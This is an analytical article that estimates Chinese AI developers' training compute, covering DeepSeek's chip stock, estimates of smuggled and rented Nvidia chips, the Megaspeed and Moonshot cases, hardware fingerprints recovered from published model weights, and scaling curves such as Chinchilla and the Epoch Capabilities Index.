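DeepSeek trained one model on 2,048 chips for about two months. The 50,000 figure covers all the chips it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. These chips were in more than one place, and the two companies used them for financial trading, research, training and serving users. A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them, and most AI companies have far more chips than they use for any one training run.

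The estimate of 50,000 chips covered a mix of Nvidia models, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis added that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. If the remaining 30,000 were all H20s, the whole stock had the peak speed of about 24,500 H100s. That is about half the speed of 50,000 H100s, but still twelve times that of the cluster that trained V3.

SemiAnalysis stated the 50,000-chip figure as a belief and referred readers to its commercial Accelerator Model for the detailed analysis. It said it was confident, however, that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. It estimated the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion, or about $32,000 for each of the 50,000 chips. At that price, $500 million would buy about 16,000 chips, so the more confident spending claim supports only about a third of the chip estimate.

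Other evidence makes it likely that DeepSeek had well over 2,048 chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, an earlier generation of Nvidia chip, in 2021, before any export restrictions. DeepSeek's job advertisements claimed access to tens of thousands of chips without usage limits, though recruiters have an incentive to exaggerate. SemiAnalysis also took the lack of a compute figure in the original R1 paper as a sign that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had, but this argument is weak because many developers disclose nothing about their hardware.

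The estimate of 50,000 chips weakens the case that DeepSeek stole something, though people often cite it to discredit the company. The more chips DeepSeek had for experiments, the less surprising it is that its researchers found a good training method themselves. How it obtained the 10,000 H100s is a separate matter. SemiAnalysis attributes the size of the cluster mainly to slow export controls.

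### How loosely a stock of chips limits a training run

Every estimate of a company's chips has the same problem, because training shares those chips with other uses. MiniMax's cost of sales was $95.8 million in the first half of 2026. In earlier years, more than 90% of this cost came from running models for customers. If that is still true, serving customers took about $86 million, compared with the $228 million or so left for R&D compute. That would be roughly a quarter of the company's compute, and any experiments would further reduce the share left for training.

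The number of models a company releases does not show how it divides its chips. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said on the earnings call that the two share a base model and that the company spent a month on expanded reinforcement learning to make GLM-5.3. An analyst who assumed that each release was pre-trained separately would count the same large run twice.

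GLM-5.3-Flash had a new design, with 18 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens of pre-training data. By the 6ND rule, its pre-training took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's, so 2,048 H800s could have done it in about two months. The company was using more than 100,000 chips to serve customers.

A developer's stock of chips limits how much computation it could have performed. DeepSeek could have performed about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days using only the 20,000 H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate at 35% utilization. That is 16 times as many as V3's pre-training used, but reaching it would have required DeepSeek to stop all other work on those chips and link chips at different sites. National totals give an even looser limit. A million H20s could perform about 120 times as many operations as V3's pre-training used in the same 90 days, but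 no single developer had them all.

Such a ceiling shows a supply gap only if the model's training compute exceeds it, and V3's is far below. About 1,300 H800s running for 90 days could supply the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, so V3 has no supply gap under any serious estimate of the company's chip stock.

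## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Chinese developers get access to restricted Nvidia chips in two main ways that aren't counted in legal sales to China. Smugglers bring chips into the country in breach of US export controls, and companies outside China install chips in foreign data centers and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. Such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. Rented chips are on record, but in another country's imports and under another company's name.

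### Where the law draws the line

A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a site in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, dates this requirement to November 2023 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So Alibaba could not buy restricted chips for a data center in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them there from a non-Chinese owner. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network falls outside the controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on developers' engineers who flew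 abroad with suitcases of hard drives to take training data to the chips.

BIS closed much of this route on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data center supplying Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. On that many chips, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have taken about five months instead of two, and a run ten times as large would take four years.

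Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm also calls the rule's position on the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Models released before the rule may have used any number of rented chips, whether or not the rentals were legal.

### Estimating the total

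There is no register of smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of smuggling through the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with evidence from outside China, namely indictments and news investigations that describe chips as missing or diverted. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the figure up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

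The resale estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them online. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Mid-range values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. The lowest values give fewer than 8,000, and the highest give 1.8 million. Over the two years, the estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

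Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than either estimate's own because averaging lets errors cancel, but this works only if the two estimates' errors are independent. The detection rate matters even more, since the total is eight times as large if journalists and prosecutors catch 10% of smuggling as it is if they catch 80%. Two of the listed cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the list's H100-equivalents, and both are still in dispute.

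Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for counting dealers.

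These estimates leave out rental abroad. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) says smuggling and rental together "probably" make up "almost half" of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, alongside an estimated 660,000 smuggled. To reach "almost half", Chinese companies would have to rent about half a million more abroad. If they rented exactly that many, Epoch AI's range for smuggling would put the combined share anywhere from 40% to 64%, and uncertainty about rental would widen this further. "Almost half" is therefore plausible, but a third or two thirds would not be surprising.

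### Megaspeed

Smuggling cases often come to light when two records that should match don't. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Trade records show that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, which Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to 111,000 H100s, since most seem to have been Blackwells.

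Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. But according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

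Part of the shortfall may have an innocent explanation. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone. If auditors visited before installation, these chips could have been in crates, which would account for about a third of the missing 50,000. That would fit Nvidia's account of the warehouses and explain why the missing chips were mostly new models. But smugglers also prefer new models, so this pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

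The November imports create a different problem, because Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia did so because Megaspeed resisted inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)). Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's general counsel had told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity around a Megaspeed executive, according to a person familiar with the call. Megaspeed maintains that it cooperated with inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). A credible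 census could establish the chips' current locations, but not necessarily their earlier ones.

The 50,000 missing chips are the worst case for export enforcement, but they matter less for estimating Chinese developers' compute than the coverage suggests. If they really were in warehouses, they weren't training anything. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found were part of Megaspeed's business of renting to Chinese companies, so many of them may have trained or run Chinese models without any smuggling.

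Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. How many of these Megaspeed bought is unclear. If the figure is right, those shipments contained more chips than all the alleged diversions through 2025 on Epoch AI's list combined.

### Prosecutions and procurement records

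In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. The indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, which Bloomberg identified as a Bangkok firm called OBON, according to Grunewald. He points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Epoch AI puts the order at about 80,000 chips, which at 1.4 kilowatts each would draw 112 megawatts. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a little-known firm would have had to occupy a large part of the country's capacity to use what it bought.

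This reasoning shows that the servers probably weren't running in Thailand, but not that they all reached China. The indictment alleges that most of them went there, but traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence comes from news reports, the lower limit is zero.

Smaller cases are often better documented. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). At $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips, three times as many as DeepSeek reported using for V3. In another case, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at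 eight per server (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). So even a modest smuggling operation can supply enough chips for a large training run, if they all go to one developer.

Public records inside China show far fewer chips. The research nonprofit C4ADS searched six months of government procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million or perhaps 500 chips, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together, these findings come to little more than a thousandth of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi expects them to understate the true volume because they include only chips that the documents name. They are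 good evidence that smuggled chips reach Chinese buyers, but they help very little in estimating how many. They also provide no information about the leading AI companies, which don't publish their purchases the way a state university does.

### Moonshot's disputed servers

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is one of the few leading companies that officials have publicly tied to particular restricted chips. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported that its Kimi K3 attracted attention in July 2026 for approaching the best American models with comparatively limited computing resources. Within days, Michael Kratsios accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused it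 of distilling an Anthropic model. His statement gave no evidence for the claims about chips, and "likely" leaves open whether the chips were used to train K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with him, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Chinese financing filings, which surfaced in November, appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, though the company disputes them. The filings name the owner as a drone distributor, which bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. If the filings are genuine, someone moved restricted chips into China through companies with no obvious use for them.

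The quantity is small, however. With eight chips each, 32 servers hold 256 B300s, which have about the same 8-bit speed as 580 H100s. At 35% utilization for 90 days, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the number used to pre-train V3. That would be useful for experiments or for serving customers, but it would not explain a near-frontier model. Published weights alone cannot show whether a model was trained on smuggled or rented chips, because they may contain traces of the type of chip used but not of its owner or location.

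Moonshot's search for rented chips abroad involved far larger amounts. In early November it was looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe, which US law did not then restrict (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it mainly wanted chips for running its models but also asked about training clusters. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after BIS announced the new rule.

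At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $150 million buys 50 million hours on Blackwell chips, enough for about 40 runs the size of V3's pre-training. Moonshot won't get that compute from this deal. But a developer that signed a similar contract a year earlier could have trained a much larger model than seems possible with its known chips, without breaking any US law that was clear at the time.

### How far a visible count can be off

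If half of China's AI compute is hidden, a count that includes only legal imports and domestic chips is too low by a factor of two on average. For a single developer, the factor is

true compute ÷ visible compute = 1 + hidden ÷ visible,

and the hidden part need not be spread evenly. Suppose ten developers have 10,000 visible chips each, and there are another 100,000 hidden chips among them. If one developer gets 40,000 of these, it has five times as many chips as outsiders can see. The other nine have on average only 1.7 times as many.

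Observers suspect a developer when its model looks too good for its known chips, and a developer with many hidden chips is more likely to produce such a model. The average factor of two is therefore probably too small for suspected developers.

Correcting for smuggled or rented chips makes sense only when the original count left them out. MiniMax's accounts include what it paid for cloud computing, wherever the chips were, so doubling an estimate based on them would count rented chips twice. SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek already included 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute also includes smuggled chips. Adding half a million rented H100-equivalents would raise China's share to about 13% and reduce the American advantage from about seven to one to a little under six to one, though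 hidden chips can change the estimate for a single company much more.

### Which mismatch hidden chips can explain

Smuggled chips or computing rented abroad would directly explain why a developer seems to have too little compute for its model. Both are common enough that an analyst should consider them before stolen weights. Stolen weights would also have to come from someone whose model matched the released one.

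Finding more chips doesn't change a performance gap, because the analyst calculates it from the model's parameters and training tokens. If the analyst discovered another 50,000 chips in the developer's warehouse, both numbers would stay the same, and a model that performs as if it had ten times its training compute would still have that tenfold gap.

One exception is a developer that underreports its training tokens. To conceal a tenfold difference, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on 148 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 20,000 H800s in the same 54 days. Hidden chips would make such a lie feasible, and the apparent mismatch between compute and performance would then come from undisclosed chips.

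Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if the developer says nothing false, because a compute estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves it out. At 20% utilization, 5,000 hidden H100s running reinforcement learning for 90 days would perform 7.7 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as V3's pre-training. If a model's pre-training used 3 × 10^24 operations but it performs like one that used 3 × 10^25, counting this reinforcement learning would reduce the apparent gap from tenfold to just under threefold. This makes the large assumption that an operation of reinforcement learning improves performance as much as an operation of pre-training. For some skills, such as mathematics, the benefit could be higher.

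The developer could instead use the same chips to generate training text. With 7.7 × 10^24 operations, a model with 100 billion active parameters could produce 38 trillion tokens, over twice the size of V3's training set. The developer could discard most of them and keep the best. It could also use hidden chips to train a larger model that it never releases, then train a smaller model on the larger one's answers. Outsiders would see an unusually good small model and might wrongly suspect that it had learned from a rival's answers.

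Experiments are the hardest use of hidden chips to detect. A developer could try hundreds of recipes on them, then carry out a modest final training run and publish only accurate figures. The hidden chips would have caused a real performance gap. But a developer that stole a rival's recipe could carry out the same final run and publish the same figures, so an analyst could not tell from the compute estimate which had happened.

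## Identifying training hardware from published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can sometimes work out which type of chip it was trained on. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of Blackwell chips in six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one for any of the four companies. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

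### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

Before training begins, software fills the model with starting weights that look random but that a formula calculates from one number, called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same weights. PyTorch, which most developers use for training, uses a formula called Philox.

A chip generates billions of starting weights by dividing the work among threads, small tasks that run at the same time. For a large enough array of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*). The H100, H200 and H800 each have 132 cores, so they use 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296 threads.

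Each thread has its own list of random numbers, which depends on the seed, and the threads take turns filling the array. On an H100, the threads' first numbers fill positions 1 to 270,336, and thread 1's second number goes in position 270,337. A B200 has more threads, so position 270,337 gets the first number from thread 270,337, and thread 1's second number goes in position 303,105. The two chips therefore arrange the same numbers differently from position 270,337 onwards.

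Training then changes most of the weights, but some stay almost exactly as they were. For example, developers reserve entries in the model's vocabulary for tokens that never appear in the training text, so training barely changes the weights for those entries. The other weights keep a faint correlation with their starting values.

### Searching for the seed and core count

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, looking for the one whose starting weights best matched what survives of the original ones in each published model. Philox can calculate any number in a thread's list without calculating the earlier ones, which helps make such a large search practical. He then tested the winning combination, unchanged, on weights he had left out of the search, to guard against a combination that fit the first set only by luck.

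Unemployment Labs reports the strength of each match in sigma, a measure of how far a result lies from what chance typically produces. Two lists of n unrelated numbers typically have a chance correlation of around 1/√n, which is one sigma. For 100 million weights, one sigma is a correlation of 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.01, far too faint to notice in any single weight, would be a 100-sigma result.

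Trying many combinations makes a lucky match more likely. An accidental result above 7.3 sigma occurs about once in 7 trillion tries, and Unemployment Labs expects the best chance match in its whole search to reach about 8 sigma. Each of the six models has at least one match far above that, from 49 sigma for the lowest model to 1,385 for the highest. The weakest individual test reaches 20 sigma, which would happen by accident less than once in 10^88 tries. The matches are too strong to be coincidence, but something else could have caused the same pattern.

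### Which models match Blackwell

| Model | Released | Cores | Matching chips | Company's earlier model that matches Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |
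| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so the six models probably represent five large training runs. Moonshot also published Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of K2.7-Code's weights date from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

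The disputed filings appear to show Moonshot renting 32 B300 servers in China. A B300 has 148 cores, so those servers could have produced the new part of K2.7-Code but not K3's starting weights, which match a chip with 152 cores. Those weights are consistent with Michael Kratsios's accusation in July that Moonshot had GB300 servers, although the method can't distinguish a GB300 from a GB200.

Other Chinese developers seem not to have switched. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained the model on other specialized AI chips. The missing pattern only weakly supports that statement, because the traces could also have faded or Meituan could have generated the starting weights another way.

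### How reliable the matches are

DePue also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time. However, a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of training Nemotron 3 Ultra, and that model's weights match 152 cores, as K3's do.

The tests on physical chips are more convincing. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) describes how DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 with the seed he had recovered for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 469 rows of starting weights, 461 had a correlation above 0.99 with the published model, and 445 were identical bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows survived well enough to test, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

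DePue found one other chip that could produce the same layouts, AMD's MI300X, which is also under US export restriction. It normally uses a different number of cores, but an engineer can configure it to use 148 or 152. AMD and Nvidia chips perform one of the calculations slightly differently, so DePue looked at 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two give different results. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The remaining 14 matched neither.

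This test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them too, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. The physical test on K3 does not rule out AMD, since a suitably configured MI300X would produce the same layout.

Tom's Hardware called the findings "strong evidence" in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. According to Antipov, however, nobody had independently confirmed all the results as of November 16.

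### Estimating the number of chips

The trace indicates the type of chip but not how many there were. To estimate the number, Unemployment Labs used the hardware method in reverse:

number of chips = C ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

It calculated the training compute C with the 6ND rule and assumed 35% utilization. It also assumed that each run lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash, and that the developer trained each model on the type of chip that created its starting weights.

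| Model | Best estimate of Blackwell chips | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 |

The best estimate for K3 is a range because it depends on the assumed length of the run. Training would take 3,000 chips over two months or 2,000 over three, which is 6,000 chip-months in both cases. If each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, 6,000 chip-months at 35% utilization comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. At 20% utilization, the same run would need 3,500 to 5,250 chips.

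As a check, Unemployment Labs applied the calculation to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This shows that the calculation works when the inputs are accurate, but the amount of training data and the length of the run are less certain for the newer models.

Antipov gives higher figures from the same investigation, with about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 (range 7,000 to 22,000) for all five runs. The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Unemployment Labs may have revised its estimates. DePue has little confidence in the chip counts, and the difference is well within their error ranges.

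Unemployment Labs estimates the cost of the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million, assuming $70,000 per chip. It based this price on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, intended for use by TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, cost more than $2.5 billion. But a developer could rent chips instead. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, K3's 6,000 chip-months would cost about $13 million.

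### From starting weights to training

Creating the starting weights is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one set of chips and train the model on another. In principle, a single Blackwell server could leave the trace. The evidence that DeepSeek had any Blackwell chips is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it had 2,000 of them.

Still, the simplest procedure is to create the starting weights on the cluster that will train the model. The main alternative is that a company created them on a few Blackwells and trained the model on Chinese chips. This is less likely because Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Training on Hoppers is harder to rule out, because three of the four companies had used them shortly before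 and DeepSeek had used them for its previous generation. K2.7-Code also shows that different parts of one model can come from different chips.

Even if Blackwells did all the training, the weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Сизов (2026), in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, points out that the chips could have been in a data center abroad without breaching export law. All six models came out before November 19, when BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese customers.

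US officials had accused Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and using others abroad, and the trace is consistent with either. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official who accused DeepSeek in February said its Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. The official also said the company was expected to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters about the accusation. If the official meant V4, the November findings support the claim about Blackwell but not the claim about Inner Mongolia, and any attempt to remove the signs missed this one.

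Now that developers know about the trace, they can easily hide it by creating the starting weights on an unrestricted chip and copying them to the Blackwell cluster. In models started after November 2026, a Hopper match will therefore be weaker evidence that the developer had no Blackwells than it is in older models.

The method also needs published weights, so it doesn't work on closed models such as OpenAI's. A model's answers also contain numerical traces of the hardware that runs it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model, prompt and software can give different outputs on different chips, even with settings that should make the output repeatable. These differences could help identify the chip that runs a model, which may not be the chip that trained it.

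Researchers have done little work on what else published weights reveal about training. Slides from the University of Southern California's INK Lab call this an open question and suggest looking for signs of the training algorithm Muon. Muon evens out the size of each update in different directions, which might leave a similar evenness in the weights.

### Chips and seeds as evidence about theft

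The Blackwell trace in Kimi K3 shows that Moonshot used Blackwell chips for this model, which makes it doubtful that the company had as little compute as it seemed to. If outsiders counted only Moonshot's Hoppers, they left out these faster chips, and that omission might explain an apparent supply gap.

Identifying the training hardware does not show that the hidden chips were sufficient. Unemployment Labs calculated how many chips K3 would have needed, so an analyst who treated that number as Moonshot's supply would find that supply matched need regardless of how many chips Moonshot had. Showing that Moonshot had enough requires separate evidence of quantity, such as a rental contract or shipping records.

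The seed provides separate evidence about whether the developer created the model itself. If Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model's weights and trained them further before releasing them as K3, any surviving traces would come from the starting weights that Anthropic generated. The search would then recover Anthropic's seed and the layout of Anthropic's chips. K3 and K3.1-Pro illustrate how a shared seed can reveal a common origin. The Blackwell layout alone is weak evidence for or against copying, because American developers use Blackwell chips too.

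Outsiders can't complete this test because they don't know the seeds of closed models, but Anthropic or OpenAI could compare the recovered seed with its own records. If none of the company's models had used that seed and layout, that would be strong evidence that K3 was not a copy of one of them. A match would not be conclusive, because engineers often choose the same conventional seeds, such as 42 or 1234, and two unrelated models with the same seed, layout and software settings can have identical starting weights. After a match, the company would also have to compare the trained weights.

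Even if Moonshot used its own seed, it could still have distilled a rival's model or used stolen methods. A developer can generate starting weights from its own seed and then train them on a rival model's answers or using a rival's secret methods.

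## How much capability a given amount of compute should buy

To measure a performance gap, an analyst needs a curve showing how capable models of a given date normally are for their training compute, and an estimate of how far ordinary models deviate from it.

### From prediction error to test scores

The first such curves described a model's error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the error falls smoothly as developers add weights, training text and compute. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that researchers call Chinchilla, after the model that tested it:

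L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training would remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between more weights and more tokens, would lower the loss to 1.86 and raise the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from about 14% to 15.5%.

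An improvement of that size can change a test score a lot or not at all. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task triples, from 12% to 36%. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, all models too weak to beat guessing score about 25%, and on an easy test all good models score close to 100%. The loss is also an average over every kind of text, most of which has little to do with the skill that a given test measures. Post-training can greatly improve a model's answers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

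### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because any single test is too easy for some models and too hard for others, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

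expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

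Software then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have models in common. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI calculation does not use compute or release dates, so comparing a model's ECI with its training compute is not circular unless the compute was itself estimated from benchmark scores.

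A single score such as the ECI doesn't show how a model's abilities vary between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models score higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicts, and lower on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A developer that concentrates on skills that many benchmarks measure, such as mathematics, can raise its models' ECI more than their general usefulness.

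### The slope of the curve

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To separate the two, k is estimated within families of models that share training methods and differ mainly in size. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, the average gain was about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, with individual families between 7 and 11. A line fitted to all models is steeper, at about 12 points, but it overstates the effect of compute because later models usually had both more compute and better methods. Adding release date to the regression gives a gain of about 9 points a year at constant compute, but compute grew as methods improved, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

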